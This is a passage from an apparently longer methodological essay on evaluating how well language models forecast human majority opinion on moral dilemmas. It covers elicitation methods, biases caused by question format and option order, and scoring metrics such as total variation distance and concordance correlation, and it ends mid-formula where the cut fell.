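Suppose a model calls pushing the man off the footbridge permissible but predicts that most people would call it wrong. Because the forecast differs from the model's stated verdict, the model did not simply repeat one as the other. Only the human answers can show whether the forecast is accurate. GPT-3.5's mistake about experience in government shows that a model can distinguish the majority view from its own and still get the majority view wrong.

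When a model's own verdict is the same as its answer about the majority, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned the majority view and happen to reach the same verdict itself, or it may have no separate representation of that view and give its own verdict instead. If its verdict matches the actual majority view, its answer will be correct in either case.

A high score can hide this problem. Suppose a model's own verdict matches the human majority on 80 of 100 dilemmas. If the model always projected its own view, it would score 80 on the majority question without any separate knowledge of other people. Now suppose it scores 85, getting those 80 right and 5 of the other 20. It looks like a good forecaster, but it was right on only a quarter of the dilemmas where its own verdict differed from the majority's.

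The same reasoning gives a formula for comparing the two scores. Let $d$ be the share of yes-or-no items on which the model's own verdict and its forecast differ, and let $q$ be the share of *those* items on which the forecast matches the majority. Wherever the two answers differ, exactly one of them matches the majority, so

$$\text{forecast score}-\text{own-view score}=d\,q-d\,(1-q)=d\,(2q-1).$$

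With $d$ at 10 per cent, as in the common-sense study, even a forecast that was right on 80 per cent of the differing items would raise the score by only 6 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that the two scores were roughly equal for most models, but this is expected when $d$ is small and is weak evidence of whether models understand other people's views. An evaluator should therefore report the forecast score separately for the items on which the model's own verdict and the human majority disagree, and add more such items if the test has few.

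This check requires the model's own verdict, which developers have deliberately made harder to get. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, asks Claude by default to be balanced on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. If someone asks directly, Claude may decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, say that on moral questions the assistant should generally give context, including laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance, except on clear wrongs such as violations of fundamental human rights. Neither document gives a model a reason to refuse a question about what most people think, because that question asks for a fact about people.

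A model following the OpenAI guidance may reply to "Is it permissible?" by describing social norms. It has then answered something close to the majority question, although the evaluator asked for its own view. If its answers to the two questions agree, it may have given the majority's view both times, rather than its own.

Refusals further complicate the comparison. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) put published dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, which occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences. The study then used a standard follow-up prompt that asked the model to choose one of the options. This is reasonable, but the evaluator should mark the resulting answers, because a model may answer differently when pressed.

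Missing answers can also be concentrated in one question. In the whistleblowing study, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to more than 99 per cent of the prompts about rightness and about what people do, but to only 82 per cent of the prompts about what it would do itself. The paper attributes unusable replies mainly to technical failures, but these should affect all three questions about equally. It seems more likely that the model sometimes did not answer the personal question. Before comparing the model's own verdicts with its forecasts, an evaluator should drop every dilemma on which either answer is missing.

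### Answers that depend on the format

The moral scenarios in MMLU are a fair attempt at asking for the majority view, and their wording is better than most. The model must judge whether the narrator does something clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the U.S. as of 2020". This wording names a country and a year, and it directs the model away from its own view. But "ordinary moral standards" is less exact than asking what most people think, since a society can have a standard that most of its members privately reject.

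The answer format lowered the scores of early models. Each item contains two unrelated scenarios, such as wearing a fake moustache to a costume party and watering a neighbour's lawn for pay. The model has to judge both and then pick the letter for the right combination: both wrong, only the first, only the second, or neither. In tests of models from 2023, asking about one scenario at a time improved accuracy by 37 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved just as much when both scenarios stayed in the question but short statements replaced the lettered combinations. The same change recovered 63 per cent of the lost accuracy for Vicuna-13B. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the original score did not predict which would do better on single scenarios. The early scores therefore understated how well these models could judge each scenario, though the penalty seems to have disappeared by GPT-4.

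The items are also meant to be easy for people. The benchmark's makers kept only scenarios on which four out of five people agreed. This excludes most contested dilemmas, but less reliably than it sounds. If the population is split 60 to 40 on a scenario, there is about a 42 per cent chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people will agree.

The evaluator can check for such effects by asking a sample of the questions in a second format, with one case at a time and answers in words. If the scores change a lot, or the models' ranking changes, the original test was partly measuring how well models handle its format.

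### A lean towards "no", and towards doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two further biases. They asked models to decide as a person would in realistic dilemmas, or to advise someone, rather than to give the majority view. In the first study, they compared the models' answers on 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. When following a moral rule conflicted with bringing about the best result, the models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did. In a second study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put, a tendency that people did not show.

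A bias towards answering "no" is easy to confuse with a bias towards doing nothing. If the question is "Should she pull the lever?", a model with either bias answers "no". If the question is "Should she leave the lever alone?", a model with the first bias still answers "no", but a model with the second answers "yes".

Reversing the question is therefore the basic check for a lean towards "no". Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers "yes" in 45 per cent of runs when the question is whether most people would judge an act acceptable, and in 25 per cent when it is whether most people would judge it unacceptable. If the wording made no difference, the two shares would add up to 100. They add up to 70. If the lean towards "no" is equally strong in both versions, the evaluator can cancel it by averaging the first share with the complement of the second:

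$$\frac{0.45+(1-0.25)}{2}=0.60 .$$

The first question alone suggests that the model predicts most people would reject the act, but the corrected figure suggests the opposite. One model failed this kind of test in *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025), frequently giving the same answer to both questions in an opposing pair.

"Do most people find this acceptable?" and "Do most people find this unacceptable?" can both be correctly answered "no". If 45 per cent of people call an act acceptable, 40 per cent call it unacceptable and the rest are unsure, neither side has a majority. Asking which answer the largest number of people chose avoids this problem. It is also no longer a yes-or-no question, although "yes" and "no" may still be among the survey's options.

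The whistleblowing study did not reverse its questions, so "yes" always meant reporting. A lean towards "no" would have lowered all three shares, but it could not easily have produced the difference between them unless it was stronger for some endings than for others.

A lean towards inaction needs another check, because reversing the question leaves the act unchanged. Rewriting the case so that the same deaths follow from doing nothing might change how people judge it. It is simpler to sort the dilemmas by whether most people favoured acting, and compare the model's error rates in the two groups. A model with this bias will miss majorities for action far more often than majorities for inaction. People often judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, so a forecast that most people would favour doing nothing may well be right.

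### The order and names of the options

Models can also favour an option because of its place in the list or its label. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral judgements. They conclude that the presentation of the options confounded earlier results, which invalidates claims about how closely models agree with people. Those studies asked for models' own judgements, but questions about the majority view often use the same lists of lettered options, and there is no obvious reason why they would be unaffected.

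An evaluator can check whether order or labels affect the forecast by varying them separately. With two options, the evaluator puts "acceptable" first in half the prompts and second in the rest, and uses both sets of labels with each order, which makes four prompts per dilemma. If the model forecasts the same judgment in all four, order and labels aren't determining its answer. If it always picks the first option or the one labeled A, its forecast for that dilemma is unusable, and averaging the four replies would wrongly suggest that the public is evenly divided.

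Reversing the question as well would bring the total to eight prompts per dilemma, or 1,600 for a set of 200. Most evaluators can run that many, but they may be tempted to keep whichever wording scores best. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) advises researchers who ask models how common a view is to register their wording in advance, report how consistent the answers are across wordings, and calibrate the answers against human surveys. The own-view prompts should use the same eight variations, so that any remaining difference between the model's verdict and its forecast comes from whose view the prompt asked for.

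## Getting shares of opinion rather than a single answer

The forecast "most people would call it permissible" is correct whether 58 or 95 per cent of people would do so. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the model's estimate of the response distribution, the share of people who choose each answer.

Take dilemma B again, the invented case that splits the population 58 to 42 in favour of "permissible". Suppose the evaluator puts the question to a model 100 times, and it replies "permissible" every time. The evaluator then asks it once for percentages, and it writes 70 and 30. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, measures how far each forecast is from people's answers:

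$$\tfrac12\big(|1.00-0.58|+|0.00-0.42|\big)=0.42$$

$$\tfrac12\big(|0.70-0.58|+|0.30-0.42|\big)=0.12$$

The distance is the share of answers that would have to switch for the two distributions to match. Both forecasts put the majority on the right side, but a small distance doesn't guarantee this. A forecast of 46 to 54 is also 0.12 away, yet it puts the majority on the wrong side.

### Five ways to get a distribution

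A language model writes by giving every token (a word or fragment of a word) a probability of coming next, and then choosing one. If the prompt asks for a single letter, the evaluator can read the probabilities of "A", "B" and the other options directly. Other tokens get some probability too, so the evaluator divides each option's probability $\pi_k$ by the total for all the options:

$$p_k=\frac{\pi_k}{\sum_j \pi_j}.$$

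*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) did this with the digits 1 to 5, the points on a rating scale.

Commercial models often make it difficult to get the probability of each option. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025, *Survey Response Generation*), so an unlikely option may be missing. One option can also begin with several different tokens, so the evaluator has to add up their probabilities. A model that tends to start with "My answer is" will give little probability to any of the option letters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't provide token probabilities, so *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of 78 moral dilemmas, used 20 repeated replies from it instead.

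Repeated sampling asks the model the same question many times and converts the counts of each answer into shares. It needs a temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens, above zero. If the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, repeated sampling estimates the token probabilities, with chance error that shrinks as replies accumulate. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used only five replies per question, which can give shares only in steps of 20 percentage points.

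A variant that is cheaper to run asks for many answers in one reply. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models write a string of 30 letters, as if 30 people had answered. This sample is so small that even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would have been 0.115 away from it on average.

In persona prompting, the evaluator describes people who vary in traits such as age, religion and education, asks the model how each would answer, and adds up the replies. This can fail even when the model is right about every group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 62 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women would call the act in dilemma B permissible. A model that gives each person the most common answer in their group will answer "permissible" for every man and every woman, so the total will be 100 per cent.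 As a remedy, Ahnert and colleagues tested asking for percentages for each person and averaging them. With equal numbers of men and women, that would give the correct 58 per cent.

An evaluator can extend the majority question by asking the model what percentage of people would choose each option. The prompt describes the population and the case. The evaluator can ask once or average a few replies, and rescale any set of percentages that doesn't add up to 100.

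For a numerical scale, the evaluator can ask the model for just the mean of people's ratings and their standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the mean. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They drew simulated ratings from a bell curve with the stated mean and standard deviation, cut off at the ends of the scale, and rounded each rating to the nearest permitted answer.

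A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits some contested dilemmas badly. Suppose half of people rate an act −4 and the other half rate it +4. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 4. Even if a model estimates both numbers exactly, the curve puts less than 10 per cent of ratings at the two ends, where all of the actual ratings are. The total variation distance between the curve and the actual ratings is about 0.91.

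| Method | Queries | What the evaluator needs | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probabilities | One per question | Access to the model's probabilities | The chance that the model writes an answer equals the share of people who would choose it |
| Repeated sampling | Tens or hundreds per question | A temperature above zero | The model's replies vary as people's answers do |
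| Persona prompting | One per person described, for each question | Data on the population's traits | The traits account for most of the disagreement |
| Stated proportions | One per question, or a few to average | Replies that a program can read | The model has learned how opinion divides and can put it into numbers |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | One or two per question | A numerical scale | Opinion has a single peak |

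### Why a model's randomness need not match public disagreement

Survey answers vary because people differ, whereas a model's replies to one prompt vary because the program picks tokens at random. Nothing in that procedure makes the probability of an answer equal to the share of people who hold it. Pretraining connects the two somewhat, but how often an opinion appears in writing doesn't reliably show how many people hold it, and post-training then makes some replies more likely than others. Meister and colleagues note that answer-token probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, especially in models trained on human ratings of their replies.

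When a model is asked what most people would say, its replies shouldn't vary. A model that had learned the 58 to 42 split exactly would answer "permissible" every time, because that is the majority view. Any variation would reflect, at most, its uncertainty about which side is larger. The 100 to 0 result in the example above is therefore correct for the question asked, but it is a bad estimate of how many people hold each view.

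How much the answers vary also depends on the temperature. At temperature $T$, each option's share is proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$, where $p_k$ is its share at temperature 1. A model that splits its answers 90 to 10 at temperature 1 will split them 75 to 25 at temperature 2 and about 99 to 1 at temperature 0.5. At most one of these splits can match public opinion, which doesn't depend on the temperature.

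Meister and colleagues told a model a biased coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the ones in the prompt. It came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the probability in words. Inaccurate answer-token probabilities are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned how people's opinions divide.

### Stated shares against sampled answers

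Meister and colleagues then compared the methods on real opinions. They asked five models to simulate or estimate the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country. The questions came from political and social surveys, and from a new survey about which books people would read. They were not moral dilemmas, though many concerned contested values.

GPT-4's answer-token probabilities differed from people's answers by 0.550 on average, compared with 0.278 for its strings of 30 answers and 0.229 for its stated proportions. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is better than GPT-4's probabilities did. Adjusting the temperature reduced the distance for answer-token probabilities to 0.273 for GPT-4, but only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama 3 70B.

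Meister and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to estimate the proportions for the US survey questions and the book questions. The crowdworkers' estimates were off by 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's. The researchers don't find GPT-4's smaller error reassuring, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of those they disagree with, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

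Dillion and colleagues applied the comparison to moral judgement. They collected ratings of 144 short scenarios from 727 people, a sample representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity. Half of the scenarios came from earlier studies, and the other half were reworded versions with a different meaning. People rated each scenario on a nine-point scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). The table gives average total variation distances. The "combined" column uses the average of two distributions, one from the stated proportions and one from the stated mean and standard deviation.

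| Model | Repeated sampling | Stated proportions | Stated mean and standard deviation | Combined | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.35 | Mean and standard deviation |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 | Combined |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 | Stated proportions and combined, tied |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.39 | Mean and standard deviation |

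The researchers also asked the models for more detail about the shape of the distribution, such as how lopsided it was and where its peaks lay. By this measure, asking for that detail did worse than asking for just the mean and standard deviation, for every model. The simpler approach may have worked partly because people's ratings of these scenarios were close together, with an average standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. A bell curve fits clustered ratings like these much better than ratings of a dilemma that splits people into opposing camps.

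The table's comparison is unfair to repeated sampling, which did far worse, because the two methods used different questions. According to the supplement, the repeated prompt asked for the model's own view by having it rate "how unethical or ethical the scenario is", with no mention of other people. The prompt for stated proportions asked how a sample of human participants would answer. Both the question and the method changed, so these figures can't show how much of the gap is due to each. The results do show that asking a model for its own verdict 500 times is a poor substitute for a survey. GPT-5's average judgements correlated with people's at 0.97, so the problem was mainly that its answers didn't reproduce people's disagreement. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, in which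 models recovered averages better than human variation.

The second half of the study is a fairer test. It used 38 questions on family values and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys large probability samples of adults, in this case in 32 countries. Here the repeated prompt told the model how many people from which countries had taken part, and asked it to answer "as if you are one randomly selected participant". Both methods now concerned the same people. These are the distances for the 36 questions with fixed answer options, with all the countries pooled:

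| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Persona prompting | Not tested | 0.37 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Stated proportions | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Repeated sampling still came last by a wide margin, and this time the choice of question can't explain it. For the moral scenarios, it also took 72,000 queries per model (500 replies to each of 144 prompts), while stated proportions took 144 plus occasional retries.

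Asking a model to state proportions can fail in ways that the averages don't show. Qwen-3-32B gave a usable set of nine proportions for only 81 of the 144 moral scenarios, even though the researchers retried each failure once. On the 73 scenarios where every method worked, its stated proportions were slightly closer to people's ratings than its repeated samples were by total variation distance (0.54 against 0.61). They were much further away by earth mover's distance (1.95 against 1.10), which also counts how far along the scale the misplaced answers have to move, so many of those answers were far from where they belonged. An evaluator who silently drops unreadable replies would report only on the scenarios that the model could handle.

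Restricting the tokens a model can choose from should prevent invalid output, but it can't make the percentages accurate. Ahnert and colleagues used this method with their models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

### Where later tests disagree

Stated proportions have performed fairly well in later work, with exceptions. Ahnert and colleagues asked ten open models to predict how individual respondents in the United States and Germany had voted or answered questions about social change. They compared eight methods over 32 million simulated responses and added up the predictions for groups such as women or people in their thirties. Stated proportions cut the total variation distance by about 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 German election, compared with reading the first token's probabilities. For the 2016 American election, the improvement was only 0.03 and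 not statistically significant.

Forcing a single valid answer was the best way to predict one person's vote. It was also less sensitive to the order and labels of the options. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the larger models' agreement across different versions of the options was 0.74 for a forced choice, 0.60 for stated proportions and 0.27 for first-token probabilities. Letting models reason at length before answering used far more computation and did not consistently improve results.

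*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that, on nine tasks, most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution of a population's answers than when they simulated the answers. The reverse was usually true of models trained specifically on human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second among all the models when sampled and last when it had to state the distribution. Such training may teach a model to vary its answers as people do, which would explain the difference. Evaluators can't assume that the best method for one model is the best for another.

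Liu and colleagues found that stated proportions and token probabilities often gave different top answers, but stated proportions were not clearly better at identifying the most common human answer. On the World Values Survey, with partial credit for near misses, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.809 with stated proportions and 0.799 with token probabilities, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.791 and 0.813. Stated proportions did come closer to matching how evenly people's answers were spread. On a scale where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means that every answer is equally popular, people's answers scored 0.75, stated proportions 0.85 and token probabilities 0.32 across three sets of survey questions and six models.

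The stated proportions were too even, which can make a model look better informed than it is. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B for proportions without naming a country, then compared them with opinion in 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options, so an almost even forecast fitted them well.

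A small error on a contested dilemma can also be misleading. On dilemma B, a model that always answers 50 to 50 is only 0.08 away from people's answers, while the model that answered 70 to 30 and correctly identified the majority is 0.12 away. On dilemma A, where 85 per cent of people answer "permissible", the model that always answers 50 to 50 is 0.35 away. Evaluators should therefore include dilemmas with large majorities in the test and report what an even split would have scored.

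Liu and colleagues also object that stated proportions don't describe how the model itself will answer. They propose a weighted average of the stated proportions and the token probabilities. With this average, the distribution's top answer matched the model's own on 95.6 per cent of questions, up from 71.6 per cent, but the distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The larger distance may be acceptable to someone who wants to describe the model's behaviour, but the stated proportions alone were better for forecasting what people think.

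According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Hu and Levy (2023) argue that reading a model's probabilities is more faithful than asking the model about them. It may well be more faithful to what the model would write next, but the biased coin example shows that what a model would write can be far from what it can correctly report.

### Countries and individuals

The accuracy of the family-values forecasts varied considerably between countries. When Dillion and colleagues asked for each country's average answer, GPT-4.1's mean squared error was smallest for the United States (0.25) and largest for Japan (0.84). Llama's errors ranged from 0.15 for India to 0.64 for Japan. South Africa had Llama's second-smallest error, and France was among the five countries with the largest errors for both models, so the variation was not simply a divide between Western and non-Western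 countries.

No method was best in every country. By earth mover's distance, the combined method came closest to the human answers in 21 countries for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Llama, while stated proportions came closest in 11 for GPT-4.1 and 1 for Llama. With the best method for each country, total variation distance ranged from 0.15 (India) to 0.32 (Taiwan) for GPT-4.1 and from 0.15 (India) to 0.38 (Taiwan) for Llama. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers could identify the best one for each country only by looking at the human answers. An evaluator forecasting opinion in a country without a survey would have to choose a method in advance.

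For persona prompting, Dillion and colleagues told Llama the sex, age, country, education, employment and religion of 500 real respondents from each country, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Llama predicted each person's answers to the 36 questions, for a total of 576,000 predictions. The correlation between the predictions and the people's actual answers was 0.28, so the predictions accounted for about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in those answers. Llama's average prediction was 2.64, lower than the actual average of 2.86.

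These predictions were most accurate for Iceland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and least accurate for India, the country whose averages Llama had estimated best. A model can get a country's average right and still be wrong about most individuals if people there disagree a lot for reasons that don't appear in their demographic details. Seven facts about a person leave out most of what shapes their view on, say, whether mothers of young children should work.

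A model may also exaggerate what it has learned about a group. In the book survey, Meister and colleagues found that 25 per cent of the answers from models playing Democrats were "very likely" to read a book, compared with 12 per cent of the answers from real Democrats. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced the gap. Evaluators who have some survey data for a population can do the same if they keep those questions out of the test.

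### Can a model tell when people will disagree?

An evaluator who can't survey people about every dilemma would like to know which forecasts to doubt. Dillion and colleagues asked three of the models to estimate the standard deviation of people's ratings for each moral scenario. GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.53 with the real values, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 could partly predict which scenarios would divide people, though its estimates left most of the variation unexplained.

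GPT-5's confidence ratings for each scenario, on a scale from 1 to 7, had almost no relation to the size of its error in predicting people's mean rating (a correlation of −0.02). GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when its error was larger. But the supplement shows that the models were asked how confident they were in their own moral ratings. A model can be confident that an act is wrong without being confident that others agree, so this was not a proper test of whether it could tell when its forecasts would fail.

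The family-values questions provide a better test of the models' confidence, because the models rated their confidence in an estimate of people's average answer. Llama's errors were somewhat smaller when it was more confident, with a correlation of −0.22 across countries and questions. GPT-4.1's confidence had no reliable relation to its errors across countries and questions, and on the pooled questions it tended to be more confident when its errors were larger (a correlation of 0.35).

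On the moral scenarios, GPT-5 tended to be less confident where people disagreed more (−0.44), and its stated proportions tended to be less accurate when it was less confident (−0.39). An evaluator with a limited budget could reasonably start by surveying people on the dilemmas where a model reports low confidence or predicts wide disagreement, though high confidence is not a good enough reason to skip the survey.

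## Scoring a model's predictions against people's answers

The same forecasts can look excellent or poor depending on the score used to compare them with people's answers. For the three invented dilemmas used earlier, a model might predict that 95 per cent of people would call the act permissible in A, 70 per cent in B and 55 per cent in C.

| Dilemma | People | Model | Error in points | Majority answer (people / model) | Three-way label (people / model) |
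|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 95% | 10 | Permissible / permissible | Yes / yes |
| B | 58% | 70% | 12 | Permissible / permissible | Ambiguous / yes |
| C | 35% | 55% | 20 | Not permissible / permissible | No / ambiguous |

The correlation between the forecasts and people's answers is about 0.995, where 1 is perfect. But the forecasts are off by 14 percentage points on average, and the model predicts the wrong majority for C. If contested dilemmas get their own label, the model labels only A correctly.

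### What each score leaves out

Majority match is the share of dilemmas on which the model's majority answer matches people's, here two out of three. It is the natural score for a majority question, but it ignores the size of an error. A forecast of 99 per cent on C would have lowered the score by the same amount as the model's actual forecast.

Three-way agreement gives a model credit for recognising that people are divided. *MoCa* labels a story "yes" if more than 60 per cent of people answer yes, "no" if fewer than 40 per cent do, and "ambiguous" otherwise. But there are now two boundaries where a tiny difference can change the label. A forecast of 59 per cent counts as disagreement if 61 per cent of people say yes, but as agreement if 41 per cent do.

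Mean absolute error keeps the size of the errors. If $h_i$ is the percentage of people who call act $i$ permissible and $m_i$ is the model's forecast, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|m_i-h_i|=\frac{10+12+20}{3}=14 .$$

With only two possible answers, each term in the average is the total variation distance for that dilemma, and even a small distance can mean that the model predicted the wrong majority. The average also doesn't show whether the errors all go the same way, as they do here, where every forecast is too high. Subtracting 14 from each forecast gives 81, 56 and 41, which cuts the mean error to 4 points and gets every majority right. On these three dilemmas that would be cheating, because the correction comes from the answers the model is supposed to predict. But an evaluator can fairly estimate the bias on one set of dilemmas and correct for it on another.

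The usual correlation coefficient is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2\;\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}},$$

where $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are the averages over all the dilemmas. Only distances from the averages enter the formula, so adding 14 points to every forecast leaves $r$ unchanged, and so does doubling every distance. A high correlation is good evidence that a model can tell which of two acts people find more acceptable. It says little about whether most people accept either of them.

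A few easy cases alone can also produce a high correlation. Suppose that 2, 45, 58 and 98 per cent of people approve of four acts, and a model predicts 3, 60, 40 and 97. The model gets the majority wrong for both contested acts and ranks them in the wrong order, yet the correlation is 0.94 because the two extreme cases account for nearly all of the variation. Easy cases could contribute to results such as the correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's, which *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes as striking. The scenarios there ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone.

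Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a paper in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlation was high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. The summary describes the models' ratings as predictions of people's judgements but doesn't quote the prompt, so it's unclear whether the models were predicting people's ratings or giving their own.

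Exaggeration of this kind barely affects a correlation. If people's averages for four acts are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model's ratings are −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is exactly 1 although the model is off by 1.5 points on average. The models also used few distinct ratings. One used nine and the other 16, compared with 57 for people. Some of that clumping is unsurprising, since models tend to answer in round numbers, while an average over many people can fall between the points of a scale. The exaggeration matters more to anyone who wants to know how strongly people condemn an act.

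The concordance correlation coefficient deals with both faults, because it falls when forecasts are too high, too low or too spread out:

$$\frac{2\,s_{mh}}{s_m^2+s_h^2+(\bar m-\bar h)^2}.$$

Here $s_{mh}$ is the covariance of the forecasts with people's answers, and $s_m^2$ and $s_h^2$ are their variances. The formula gives about 0.76 for the three invented dilemmas, a fairer description of the forecasts than 0.995.

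### What to compare a score with

The model matched the majority on two of three dilemmas, but so would a program that always answered "permissible". The model's mean error was 14 points, somewhat better than the 19 points from forecasting 50 per cent every time. For majority match and three-way agreement, the fixed answer that scores highest is the most common one in the human reference.

MoCa (2023) asked models for their own judgement of whether an act was morally permissible, and compared the answers with 25 people's answers to each of 62 stories. By the three-way rule, people's answers came out as "yes" for 23 stories, "no" for 10 and "ambiguous" for 29. GPT-4 agreed with people on 41.9 per cent of the stories, less than the 46.8 per cent (29 out of 62) it would have scored by always answering "ambiguous".

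The 95 per cent interval around GPT-4's score runs from about 33 to 51 per cent, so GPT-4 may not have done worse than the fixed answer, but there is no sign that it did better. On MoCa's 144 stories about causation, where the three labels were almost equally common, GPT-4 scored 43.1 per cent and the best fixed answer would have scored 34.7. Among the moral stories with a clear human majority, GPT-4 separated "yes" stories from "no" stories with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of its errors therefore probably came from the stories that divided people.

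The human labels were uncertain too, because each was based on 25 answers. On stories that divide people as dilemma B does, where the correct label is "ambiguous", a model that predicted the population's views perfectly would be marked wrong about 37 per cent of the time.

MoCa also shows how choosing a prompt can inflate a score. It tested 25 personas with an older model, GPT-3.5-davinci-v2. Agreement on the moral stories averaged 28.9 per cent, ranging from 18.5 with the worst persona to 37.1 with the best. An evaluator should therefore choose the prompt using one set of dilemmas and report its score on another.

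Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, applied the three-way rule to newer models. They gave 22 models dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which broke a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang, and the options are "I kill the leader" and "I refuse to kill the leader". These are own-view questions. For 20 of the dilemmas, the researchers also collected answers from 132 people. They report the best-aligned model from each developer:

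| Model | Dilemmas with the same three-way label as people, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 7 |

With only 20 dilemmas, a gap of three dilemmas between two models could easily be chance. Newer models were not obviously closer to people. OpenAI's closest model was GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of its four models tested, which included GPT-5.1. The researchers found that most developers' newer models favoured obeying the rule more strongly than their older ones did, so on a contested dilemma their answers would often count as a firm "no" where people are divided.

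The rule for handling missing answers can also change a three-way score. When a model gave no valid answer to a dilemma in one of the three question formats, Sauter and Schirmer treated the model as evenly split in that format. A model that refused in all three formats would therefore be classed as ambiguous on that dilemma, and would be scored as correct if people were divided. Most of these models refused or gave invalid answers less than 5 per cent of the time, so the effect here was probably small, but it could be large for a model that refuses often.

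At the other end of the scale, an evaluator needs to know how high a good score could be. One way to estimate this is to split the human respondents into two random halves and score one half against the other. Suppose each half has 25 people. For dilemma B, each half has a 21 per cent chance of showing the wrong majority, so the two halves agree with probability

$$0.79^2+0.21^2\approx 0.67 .$$

The corresponding figures are nearly 100 per cent for A and 89 per cent for C, which brings the average to about 85 per cent. The same two halves would also differ by about 10 points in the share answering "permissible", which makes the model's error of 14 points look less bad. A model can still score higher than the agreement between halves. If it always predicted the population's majority correctly, it would match the majority in one half 91 per cent of the time, because only one side of the comparison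 would have sampling error.

*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* uses this kind of baseline to compare people across countries. Participants in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil judged how well eight types of argument applied to 54 moral opinions. The concordance between pairs of countries ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. Using random splits, the researchers estimated that two countries with identical views would reach only 0.948 to 0.965. The American and British participants' concordance of 0.92 was therefore much closer to the attainable figure than to 1. A model's concordance with a survey would need the same adjustment.

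People can also answer differently from one week to the next. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* gave the same participants the same scenarios a week apart, changing the characters' names to make the scenarios harder to remember. It counted a reversal whenever a rating crossed the middle of the scale. Such reversals limit how well anyone could predict an individual's next answer, but they don't necessarily make the majority's answer harder to predict, because the share of people on each side stays the same if equal numbers switch in each direction.

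### Whether forecasts move when people's judgements move

All of the scores above compare answers one dilemma at a time. An evaluator may also want to know whether the model responds to the features that change people's minds, such as whether the agent has to push the victim. The average marginal component effect measures this. Let $S_1$ be the stories with the feature, $S_0$ the stories without it, and $y_k$ the share of "yes" answers to story $k$. The effect is

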